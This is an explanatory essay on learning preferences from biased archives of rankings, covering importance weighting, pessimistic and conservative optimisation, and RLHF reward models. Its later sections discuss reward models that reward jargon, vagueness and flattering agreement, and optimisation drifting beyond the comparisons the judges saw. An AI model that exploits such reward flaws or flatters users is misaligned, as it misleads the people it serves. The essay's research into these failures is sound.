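In another experiment, on data from electrical stimulation of rats' brains, the language model's own belief didn't improve the search. After an expert added one informative sentence, the search needed fewer than half the tests to match the final result of Bayesian optimisation without a prior.

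### When the expert and the data share the same error

A search can detect or overcome the misleading priors in these experiments because the results it collects contradict them. But an engineer's belief may come from the same archive as the data. If that archive is skewed, the belief and the data can be wrong in the same way.

In the archive of crash boxes A, B and C, the lightest box was the best and the heaviest was the worst. The engineer may remember this and recommend very thin walls. The surrogate utility g, learned from the same three boxes, also rewards lightness, so together her recommendation and g lead the search to box D. The search simulates D correctly, but g scores the outcome highly, so even the new result seems to confirm her belief.

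DynaBO's check would not help here. It compares the prior's designs with the best design so far, using a model fitted to scores from g, and g scores thin walls very highly. DisCoMBO would probably accept the recommendation once the search had found a few thin-walled boxes with high scores. Its proof that regret vanishes assumes an unbiased model, so it doesn't cover this kind of error. Fading the prior would not help either, because the search would still follow g.

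A belief also looks better supported than it is when it draws on the same history as the archive. Suppose the archive favours thin walls over thick ones by odds of 4 to 1, and the engineer gives the same odds because she remembers the same boxes. A method that treats her belief as independent evidence multiplies the two and gets 16 to 1, although the evidence still supports only 4 to 1. The method of Hennig and colleagues needs fewer tests when the expert's prediction favours the current leader, so this agreement can end the search sooner. If early results overrate the same candidate, the method could stop with the wrong one. Hennig and colleagues acknowledge that biased extrapolation from early results can undermine their guarantee.

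The problem is less serious if g is right and only the choice of past designs was skewed. The chemists who ran almost all their reactions at pH 8 might well recommend pH 8, and their notebooks would contain little evidence against it. But any reaction they ran at another pH would show whether that pH works, and random reactions did succeed over a wide range. A search with a fading prior would eventually try other values, though perhaps not within 20 tests.

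A shared history can even be useful. If the engineer recommends designs close to the successful boxes instead of extending the trend towards lighter ones, her prior keeps the search away from D for a while. But it also keeps the search away from any new kind of box that would be better than those in the archive.

The value of the engineer's belief therefore depends on where it came from. Her recommendation of 2 mm walls adds information that the archive lacks if it rests on a calculation about how metal buckles, but very little if she makes it because the last ten boxes had them. HAPBO already adjusts how much it relies on a belief according to whether it came from a person or a language model, and it could do the same for beliefs taken from the archive. To catch an error in g, the engineer should also compare C with D directly, because her answer would depend on what she wants from a crash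 box and not on which boxes she has seen.

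## What can be done about the skew without expert knowledge?

Sometimes nobody can say where the benefit of a measurement stops, or the engineer who could has left the company. The algorithm then has only the engineer's ranking and perhaps some facts about how the archive came about. It can give rare examples more weight or search more cautiously, and the company can start keeping better records.

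### Giving rare examples more weight

Importance weighting, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000, multiplies the loss on each example by a ratio:

r(y) = q(y) / p(y),

where p(y) is the probability of outcome y in the archive and q(y) is its probability among the cases of interest. The algorithm then minimises

(1/n) · Σ r(y_i) · loss(y_i).

The weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the cases of interest, as Ge and colleagues note. According to *Stratified Learning* (2021), Shimodaira showed that the weighted fit converges to the best function in the family for those cases. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) gives misspecification as the main reason for such corrections, since they aren't needed when the family contains the true function.

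The engineer from the earlier example gains nothing from energy absorption above 0.5, and an algorithm fits straight lines to her scores. Of 100 stored boxes, 90 are strong, with absorptions spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and 10 are weak, spread evenly below 0.5. The search will cover the whole scale evenly, so the weak boxes should carry half of the total weight. Each weak box gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each strong box gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Apart from chance variation, this weighting raises the fitted slope from 0.62 to 1, the slope that an even sample would give.

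The correction costs precision because the result now depends heavily on ten boxes. A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size, which Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, use in a method for teaching robots from comparisons:

n_eff = (Σ r_i)² / Σ r_i².

The effective sample size here is 36, so the weighted fit is roughly as precise as one from 36 equally weighted boxes. If the archive held only one weak box, that box would get a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 4.

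*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a compromise, also from Shimodaira, that raises the ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1.

| λ | Weight of a weak box | Weight of a strong box | Fitted slope | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 80 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 36 |

Halfway between no correction and full correction, the slope has moved more than half of the way to its fully corrected value, while the effective sample size has fallen by only a fifth. The survey also describes weights that divide q by a mixture of p and q, which can't exceed 2 when the mixture is equal.

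These weights depend on q, which the engineer doesn't know because she can't predict where the search will go. She can simulate a batch of plausible new designs, which nobody has to rank, and estimate the ratio by comparing them with the ranked ones. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) does this by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the groups are the same size and the classifier gives an outcome an 80 percent chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The method then truncates the weights so that a few huge ones can't dominate.

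Weights can also help choose the family of functions. In an archive full of strong boxes, a flat line predicts held-out scores almost perfectly, so ordinary cross-validation gives little reason to prefer a curve with a threshold. Weighting the held-out errors by the same ratio gives the few weak boxes more influence, and the flat line then does visibly worse.

Reweighting cannot restore cases that were never recorded. Where p(y) is zero but q(y) is not, the ratio q(y)/p(y) is undefined. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the ratio stays below some limit, but its method still needs every kind of outcome of interest to have some chance of appearing in the sample. For crash boxes A, B and C, even if one comparison counts ten times as much as another, the weight on absorption, w1, could still be anything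 between −1 and 1.5.

### When the verdict decided what was kept

Importance weights based on measurements aren't enough if the expert's verdict determined which examples entered the sample. *A Data Fusion Approach for Ride-sourcing Demand Estimation* (2022) calls this endogenous sampling, as opposed to exogenous sampling, which selects on the explanatory variables. Endogenous sampling is common in transport research because finding bus passengers at bus stops is much cheaper than finding them in a general survey. But a sample of people at bus stops and car parks greatly overstates how many people take the bus.

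The economists Manski and Lerman published a correction in 1977. It weights each person who made choice j by

Q(j) / H(j),

where Q(j) is the share of the population that makes this choice and H(j) is its share of the sample. Suppose 10 percent of commuters take the bus, but half of the people interviewed do. Bus passengers then get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and drivers get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Without the weights, commuters whose true odds of taking the bus are 1 to 9 would seem to have even odds.

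The correction requires no knowledge of why people take the bus. Sample shares are often known from the sampling plan, as *Estimation and Inference on Treatment Effects Under Treatment-Based Sampling* (2017) points out for evaluations of job training. The population share is a single aggregate figure that can come from ticket sales, so the correction doesn't need an expert.

An engineering company may have such a figure too. Suppose its engineers approve 5 percent of the designs they simulate, and the archive holds 50 approved boxes and 10 rejected ones. Each approved box gets a weight of 0.05/0.833 = 0.06, and each rejected one gets 0.95/0.167 = 5.7. The effective sample size falls from 60 to 11, because nearly all the information comes from the 10 rejected boxes. If the archive held no rejected boxes, H would be zero for rejections and their weight would be undefined.

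The approval rate could still help if the simulator had saved the outcomes of all designs without the verdicts. By Bayes' rule,

P(approved | y) = Q(approved) · p(y | approved) / p(y).

If 5 percent of all simulated boxes are approved, and boxes with an absorption between 0.5 and 0.7 make up 10 percent of simulations but 60 percent of approved boxes, their chance of approval is 0.05 × 0.6/0.1 = 0.3. If boxes below 0.3 make up 40 percent of simulations and none of the approved boxes, their estimated chance is zero. Comparing approved boxes with all simulations thus provides evidence about failures, because it shows which boxes the engineers could have approved but didn't. This evidence is easy to misread when each project keeps only its best design, because a box that narrowly lost counts as unapproved, just like a useless one.

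### When the judges are unrepresentative

Poststratification applies similar arithmetic to judges. It divides them into groups and weights each group by its share of the people whose preferences matter. Suppose 80 percent of a panel are keen drivers and the rest are family drivers, and that 70 percent of the keen drivers and 30 percent of the family drivers prefer the stiffer of two cars. The stiffer car wins on the panel with 62 percent. But if family drivers are 70 percent of customers, the weighted figure is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent, so the other car wins.

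This works only if the family drivers on the panel resemble those who aren't on it, and if the weights match the panel to the right population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) compared several weightings of a survey of people who use AI assistants. The weightings that targeted AI users gave estimates close to one another and to the unweighted ones. Weighting to the general population moved the estimates by 3.6 percentage points on average and cut the effective sample size to about 620, less than a third of the actual number of respondents. The car company should weight its panel to the likely buyers of this model, not to everyone with a driving licence.

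### Keeping one failure

Suppose the company had kept a failed box F, with an absorption of 0.1 and a lightness of 0.9. Its true utility is 0.29, so the engineer ranks it last, below A. The learned function g(y) = w1·y1 + y2 must then satisfy

0.6·w1 + 0.2 > 0.1·w1 + 0.9,

which means w1 > 1.4. C still has to beat B, so w1 must also be below 1.5. At the midpoint of 1.45, box C scores 0.7 × 1.45 + 0.8 = 1.815 and the useless box D scores 0.1 × 1.45 + 1.0 = 1.145. The search returns C, as it would for every other weight in the range.

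The engineer hasn't said anything about thresholds or directions. She may not even need to rank F, if the project records show that she rejected it in favour of A. The simulation has already been run, so keeping its result takes almost no extra effort. Asking her about D during a search would have the same effect, but only if she were still available.

The failed boxes in the earlier example had a lightness of 0.1 or 0.6. F is lighter, so it raises the lower limit on w1 further:

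| Lightness of a failed box with absorption 0.1 | Lower limit on w1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.6 |

The last row is D. If D were in the log and ranked below A, w1 would have to be both above 1.6 and below 1.5, so no weighted sum could reproduce the ranking. No weighted sum fits either if the archive contains both F and the successful box E, which requires w1 to be below 0.2. A logged failure can show that the family is wrong, as the engineer's answer about D did in the earlier example, unless the algorithm picks the best compromise, which hides the contradiction.

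### Maximising a lower bound

If no failures exist and nobody can rank new examples, pessimistic estimation can still make the search more cautious. It scores each option by a lower bound on its utility instead of the best estimate, so an option needs supporting evidence as well as a high estimate to score well.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for comparisons that follow the logistic model and a utility that is a weighted sum of features. Comparisons determine only differences in utility, so the bound is on an option's advantage over a reference option:

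lower bound = estimated advantage − c · √(zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z).

The vector z contains the feature differences between the option and the reference. The matrix Σ records how much the features differed within the compared pairs, c sets the confidence level, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse defined. The penalty is large when z points in a direction along which the compared pairs hardly differed.

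Their example of why this matters has four options, with true weights of −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second.

| Option | Features | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All comparisons but one are between options 1 and 2, which have the same value of the first feature, so these comparisons give no information about its weight. The remaining comparison is between options 2 and 3, and the judge gets it wrong with probability 0.27. When that happens, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive and the algorithm picks option 1 or 2, for a regret of at least 1. The expected regret therefore stays above 0.1 no matter how many comparisons of options 1 and 2 the data contain. With option 3 as the reference, the pessimistic method heavily penalises the first feature because only one comparison gives information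 about it. The method can still learn that option 4 is best, although option 4 appears in no comparison, because many comparisons give information about the second feature. The bound on its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The choice of reference matters. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as a rule of thumb, and in this example those belong to option 2. One comparison can't establish that option 3 or 4 is better than option 2, so the method would stay with options 1 and 2 and keep a regret of at least 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Pessimism favours familiar options, so it works much better with an archive of successes than with an archive of mediocre designs.

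In the crash-box example, D's advantage over C is 0.2 − 0.6·w1. The ranking of A, B and C allows w1 to range from −1 to 1.5, so the advantage can be as low as −0.7 and a pessimistic search stays with C. Adding box E narrows the range to −1 to 0.2, which raises the lowest possible advantage to 0.08. D then wins even in the worst case, because the lower bound still assumes that the function is a weighted sum.

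### Penalising designs that look too good

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, make the learned function itself cautious. Their setting is offline optimisation, in which the search has only stored designs with measured scores and can't test new ones. From each stored design, the algorithm takes 50 small steps uphill on the current learned function. It then trains the function to minimise

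½ · (mean squared error on the data) + α · (mean of g where the steps end − mean of g on the data).

The second term lowers the scores of the designs that a search would find and raises those of the stored designs. Training repeats both steps, so it also lowers the scores of new overrated designs as they appear. If α is large enough, and under some assumptions about the network, the predictions for the designs the search reaches don't exceed their true values on average, though an individual design can still be overrated.

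Suppose the steps from A, B and C lead to D. The three boxes have an average absorption of 0.73 and an average lightness of 0.5, so the term that α multiplies is 0.5 − 0.63·w1. Minimising this term raises the weight on absorption, which is the right correction, even though the archive contains no failure. A large enough α would push w1 past the limit of 0.2 that box E imposes, but would then rank C and E wrongly. The method treats D as bad only because D is unfamiliar and scores highly, so it would do the same to an excellent new kind of box.

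Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, including robot shapes, DNA sequences and superconducting materials. Each method proposed 128 designs and was judged by the true score of its best one. Plain uphill search on an ordinary learned function reached only 0.293 when shaping an ant-like robot, although the data already contained a design that scored 0.565. The conservative version was the only method to beat the best design in the data on every task, and it averaged 0.985 after normalisation, against 0.852 for the next best method. But plain search did about as well or slightly better on the three tasks with discrete designs, so the gain depends on how easily the search can leave the region where the data are informative.

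If α is too large, the search cannot leave the data at all. Taranovic and colleagues found that the right amount of caution depends on how much data there is. Their method reweights stored robot movements by how good they seem, and a smaller effective sample size lets it move further from the data. With 500 comparisons, an effective sample size of 10 percent gave the best results on three tasks, but with 50 comparisons the best percentage was substantially larger. Archives like those of Khan and colleagues, with ten to fifty ranked examples, probably need a cautious setting.

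### Offline optimisation in 2026

Recent work focuses more on ranking designs correctly. Lyu and colleagues train mainly on pairs that contain one design from the top 20 percent of the data and one from the rest. On five standard tasks, their method had an average rank of 1.6 among seven recent methods. It scored 0.941 on the ant-like robot, compared with 0.565 for the best stored design, and 0.506 on superconductors, compared with 0.400. These scores are also for the best of 128 proposals, so a user would have to test all 128 to find it. The method doesn't penalise unfamiliar designs, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that a conservative search, or one that can decline to choose, may be preferable in high-risk settings.

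Overrated designs do more harm when there are several objectives. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Driven Offline Multi-Objective Optimization via Nested Pareto Set Learning*, explain that one overrated design can appear to dominate many good ones, which then drop out of the computed Pareto front. Applying single-objective caution to each objective tends to leave too little variety. Their method, DOMOO, instead takes smaller steps towards designs unlike the good ones in the data, then picks a varied set. It had the best average rank in their tests. *Pareto-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Offline Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) trains a generator of designs on the stored data, with more weight on those near the Pareto front, and uses no learned objective function.

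Holly, Silber and colleagues (2026), in *The Offline-Frontier Shift*, put a price on staying close to the data. Let s be the average squared distance of a set of outcomes from the Pareto front. They prove that

s(results) ≥ s(data) − d(results, data),

where d is a measure of how much the two sets of outcomes differ. If the data have an s of 0.46 and the results differ from them by only 0.1, the results can't have an s below 0.36. In their experiments, methods that generate designs resembling the data ended up further from the front than evolutionary searches on a learned function. When the researchers removed more and more of the best designs from the data, the error of the generative methods rose from 0.33 to 0.46, and that of the evolutionary searches from 0.11 to 0.17.

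These benchmarks usually withhold the best designs, whereas an archive of successes lacks the worst, so the benchmark rankings are a poor guide to which method would best avoid box D. Staying close to such an archive does little harm until the next project needs something different.

### When the data are complete and still not enough

All these remedies assume that the engineer's answers, apart from random slips, follow her utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an algorithm can infer without any such assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases:

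planner(reward) = behaviour.

Even an algorithm with complete data on a person's behaviour in every situation can't separate her reward function (what she wants) from her planner (how she chooses actions given what she wants). She may want exactly what she does and choose it flawlessly, want the opposite and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and act this way regardless. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour.

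Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, at least if simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra instructions, so a person's true wants and their exact opposite are about equally simple. The three explanations above are also among the simplest, because a short program can construct each of them from the behaviour, while a realistic account of human biases would need far more detail. There is an argument for this last claim but no proof, though the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

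This problem differs from a skewed sample. A skewed archive leaves some of the engineer's choice probabilities unknown or badly estimated, and more examples in the right places would supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that all of these probabilities are known, but the link from choices to utilities is still missing. Lacking that link is also worse than lacking a utility function's zero and scale, because the order of the outcomes can be reversed rather than left intact.

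Suppose the engineer has compared every possible pair of crash boxes many times, and always picks the heavier box when two are otherwise equal. Then every importance weight is 1, no failure is missing, and a lower bound on her utility equals the estimate. But she may value mass for its own sake, or wrongly believe that heavier boxes are stronger. Using the logistic model means assuming the first explanation without evidence.

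Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. When an engineer compares two outcomes side by side, it is reasonable to assume that she mostly prefers the one she picks. This is much easier to defend than a guess about when lowering the peak force stops helping. But if somebody told her that the extra mass adds no strength, she might start picking the lighter box. The algorithm would then have two complete records of her choices, from before and after she was told, and somebody would still have to decide which one shows what she wants.

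## Do reward models for AI systems suffer from the same problem?

A company that trains a chatbot faces the engineer's difficulty on a larger scale. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them, a function r that gives each answer a number. They use the logistic formula from the crash-box example, with r in place of g. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. For a given prompt, the ideal result is

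new probability of answer y ∝ old probability of y · exp(r(y)/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The smaller λ is, the more the chatbot favours high scores.

The reward model is thus a surrogate utility, and adjusting the chatbot is the search. An answer is both the design and the outcome, because judges read exactly what the chatbot writes. Coverage is a problem here too, because judges compare answers from one version of the chatbot and optimisation produces another version that writes different answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that stronger optimisation can make answers less like those the judges compared. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the resulting error with a coverage factor, much like the earlier bound for crash boxes.

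A learned reward function that worked for training one agent can also fail when it is reused to train another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues reused learned reward functions to train new agents from scratch in simulated control tasks. They found failures, and the severity seemed to depend partly on the data used to learn the reward function. The failures probably happen because a new agent tries things the first agent never did.

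### Where the analogy breaks

Khan and colleagues had between ten and fifty ranked examples. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training split of Anthropic's helpfulness dataset has 115,396 comparisons. Each comparison includes a rejected answer, so the dataset contains more than successes, but the rejected answers came from earlier chatbots. If a kind of bad answer appears only after strong optimisation, it is missing from the data, just as box D was missing from the engineer's archive.

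An engineer can plot the learned utility of peak force and see whether the curve makes sense. A reward model takes the text itself as input, so developers have no short list of measurements to check, and they may not know which features of an answer raise its score.

Developers of reward models also have few facts as simple as "lower peak force is better". In the datasets that Le and colleagues examined, the preferred answer was the longer one in 59 percent of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, but in only 34 percent of those in RAIL, a dataset about harmlessness. A developer who assumed in advance that longer answers are better, or that they are worse, would be wrong about one of these datasets.

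*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the set of possible answers is vast and that the chatbot changes during data collection. This change can be an advantage because developers can collect comparisons of the new chatbot's answers, much as BOPE collects the expert's judgments on crash boxes whose utility is uncertain.

### How well reward models transfer

Le and colleagues tested reward models on comparisons from sources other than their training data. They built the reward models from two families of language models, Llama and Qwen, and used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on all three in the same category. The table shows the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters when trained on the original labels of each helpfulness dataset. Random guessing would be right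 50 percent of the time.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 drops from 79.3 to 61.0 percent on Anthropic's comparisons. Some of that drop could be because these comparisons are harder, so it is fairer to compare scores within a column, where the test data is the same. A model trained on Anthropic's own data gets 72.6 percent, so training on HelpSteer3 instead lowers the score by 11.7 points.

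A larger dataset didn't make up for the mismatch. Anthropic's training split is more than six times the size of HelpSteer3's, but the model trained on it scored 11.6 points lower on HelpSteer3 than the model trained on HelpSteer3.

The study mainly tests whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Its results can also be used to compare the effects of unfamiliar data and wrong labels. Across all transfers, training on a different dataset lowered performance by an average of 5.22 points, even with the original labels. Ordinary training on the weak model's labels lowered it by only another 1.15 points.

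The 5.22 points don't measure coverage alone, because the datasets differ in several ways. Prompts average 565 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's data. HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several annotators, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from ratings by the language model GPT-4. Some of the loss may therefore come from judges wanting different things, which more varied answers wouldn't fix. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

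Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the reward model when its internal representations move far from those it had before training on comparisons. Those earlier representations are a kind of prior knowledge that needs no expert, since they come from the model's training on text. ANCHOR reduced the extra loss from weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23 points, but most of the loss from switching datasets remained. In one case it made the result worse, lowering the score of a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 from 59.4 to 56.8 percent on Anthropic's comparisons.

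Supervisors, too, can face unfamiliar cases. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a strong image classifier on labels from a weak one. The strong classifier ended up worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption that the supervisor hadn't been trained on. Their method uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each.

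### Features that reward models overvalue

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for specific errors involving five features that shouldn't make an answer better by themselves: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement with the user. For each feature, the researchers made 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in the pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote was used.

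Four open reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of the pairs, averaged over the five features. The rate was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than random guessing.

However, a strong preference for a feature isn't necessarily an error. The models chose the answer with a list 89.5 percent of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the models and people disagreed on only 12.6 percent of these pairs.

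All four models had learned from the same collection of comparisons, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of those comparisons. When only one of the two answers used jargon, judges had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time, and when only one used a list, they had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. In the controlled pairs, the average correlation between how much of a feature an answer had and whether it was preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The models had apparently turned slight tendencies in the data into strong preferences.

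One explanation is that jargon often accompanies real expertise in the training data, so training does little to teach the model to separate the two. Adding jargon without expertise exposes the mistake. But the evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because nobody retrained the models on data without this pattern.

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added the missing cases to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They kept the original chosen answer labelled as the better one, then trained the reward models further on these new pairs and some ordinary ones.

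| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattering agreement | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5 percent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

No person judged the new pairs. Their labels express the prior knowledge that adding the feature can't turn the worse answer into the better one. This was mostly right for vagueness and jargon but often wrong for lists, because people like lists, and the reward models had already matched that preference. Like a constraint on a crash box's utility, the repair can therefore fail when the prior knowledge behind it is wrong.

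It also works only for features that somebody has thought of. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends checking whether a chatbot trained with a reward model also improves on independent tests. This can reveal a problem even if nobody has identified the feature responsible.

### When the judges are skewed

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions may affect which answers judges prefer. Judges under sustained strain might favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. Suppose strain affects 20 percent of comparisons and raises the comforting answer's chance of winning those by 15 percentage points. Its overall chance of winning then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. If it would otherwise have won half the time, it now wins 53 percent of the time, and the reward model learns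 a reward gap of log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12 between the two answers. If the original chatbot gave both answers equally often, optimisation with λ = 0.1 makes the comforting one exp(0.12/0.1) ≈ 3.3 times as likely as the other.

Hiring more judges wouldn't reduce the shift if the new ones worked under the same conditions. Shared conditions could also make the judges' errors correlated. If a thousand judges work in groups of 200, and errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent judges.

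All these numbers are illustrative. Studies and press reports document psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers, and it remains open whether strain changes their choices. They propose five tests and a pilot study. The most direct test checks whether judges' preference for comforting answers grows with their exposure to distressing material, but it requires records that only the companies have. Outsiders could test whether a chatbot's extra warmth is concentrated in answers to people in distress. A positive result would not settle the cause, because a company might have made its chatbot warm on purpose.

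Judges can also disagree because they have different needs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. If 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20 percent gain 20, the average effect is a gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But 80 percent of comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the reward model learns to score answers without it higher. If 80 percent is the true share of high-income students, reweighting the judges to match the population changes nothing.

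Even unlimited comparisons can't in general show which answer has the higher average utility. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) constructs two populations that illustrate this. In the first, everyone finds answer b slightly better than answer a. In the second, half find b far better and half find a slightly better. With suitable numbers, both populations choose b two-thirds of the time, so the reward model learns the same gap for both.

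### How a copied answer changes the winner

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when judges differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't record, the model ranks answers by their average win rate against all the alternatives, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often. Under this rule, an answer's rank depends on which alternatives it was compared with.

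An example from Procaccia and colleagues has three answers, a, b and c. From best to worst, 40 percent of the judges rank them a, b, c, another 30 percent rank them c, a, b, and the other 30 percent rank them b, c, a. Each judge follows the logistic model. The table shows how many comparisons each answer wins if judges compare every pair 100 times, before and after somebody adds an exact copy of c.

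| Answer | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Total | Total after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 64 | 45 | 109 | 154 |
| b | 36 | – | 64 | 100 | 164 |
| c | 55 | 36 | – | 91 | 141 |

Answer a wins at first. Adding a copy of c gives 45 more wins to a and 64 more to b, so b becomes the winner. The judges' preferences haven't changed, and the copy adds no information about them. In Xing's earlier example, the winner changed when some pairs appeared more often than others. Here all pairs appear equally often, and the choice of answers alone changes the result. If all the judges had the same utility function and followed the logistic model, the copy would make almost no difference.

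Exact copies are easy to merge, but chatbots often produce answers that are only similar. Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original descriptions scored romance highest, but the one trained after the researchers added near-copies scored art highest.

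They solve this by weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In the example, c and its copy split c's weight between them, and a wins again. In the Paris experiment, the weighted scores stayed roughly the same when the near-copies were added. This is importance weighting with an even spread of answers as its target, but the answers the optimised chatbot writes may not be evenly spread. The Paris experiment covers a single question with simulated judges, and it doesn't show how often near-copies change the result in real datasets.

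Siththaranjan and colleagues leave the sample as it is and try to detect disagreement among the judges. Their reward model learns a distribution of scores for each answer, which is wide when judges seem to apply different standards. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, where some judges had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 percent of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Their model did better only when it scored each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its distribution, which reduced the figure to 13.4 percent. Without that rule, it preferred the harmful answer for 32.1 percent of the prompts. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent with the rule.

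### Inverse reward design

That method is cautious where judges disagree. An older proposal is cautious where the person who wrote the reward function had nothing in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a designer who writes a reward function by hand and has certain training situations in view. They treat what she writes as evidence about the true reward function:

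P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over true reward functions. If two candidates differ only about something absent from the training situations, the written reward supports both equally, and only the prior can distinguish them.

In the experiment, a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. The training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the designer wants the robot to arrive quickly and stay off the grass. The test map also has 5 percent lava, which she forgot to mention. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through the lava. With inverse reward design, the posterior contains many possible weights for lava. The robot samples some of these weights, plans for the worst one, and goes around the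 lava, just as the pessimistic search avoided box D.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, and it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it received 50 numbers for each square and had no lava indicator. The method worked nearly as well in the harder version when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did worse when she first used a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

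Like the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues, planning for the worst case requires a reference point. The robot's average behaviour in training was the best reference point in these tests, so when the robot was uncertain, it tried to do what it had done in training. This suits a test map that closely resembles the training map but might not suit a very different one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. The method also assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of known features, and that the designer makes no systematic errors. The method would be hard to apply to a chatbot, since nobody can list the features of a good answer or all the situations that the judges' comparisons represent.

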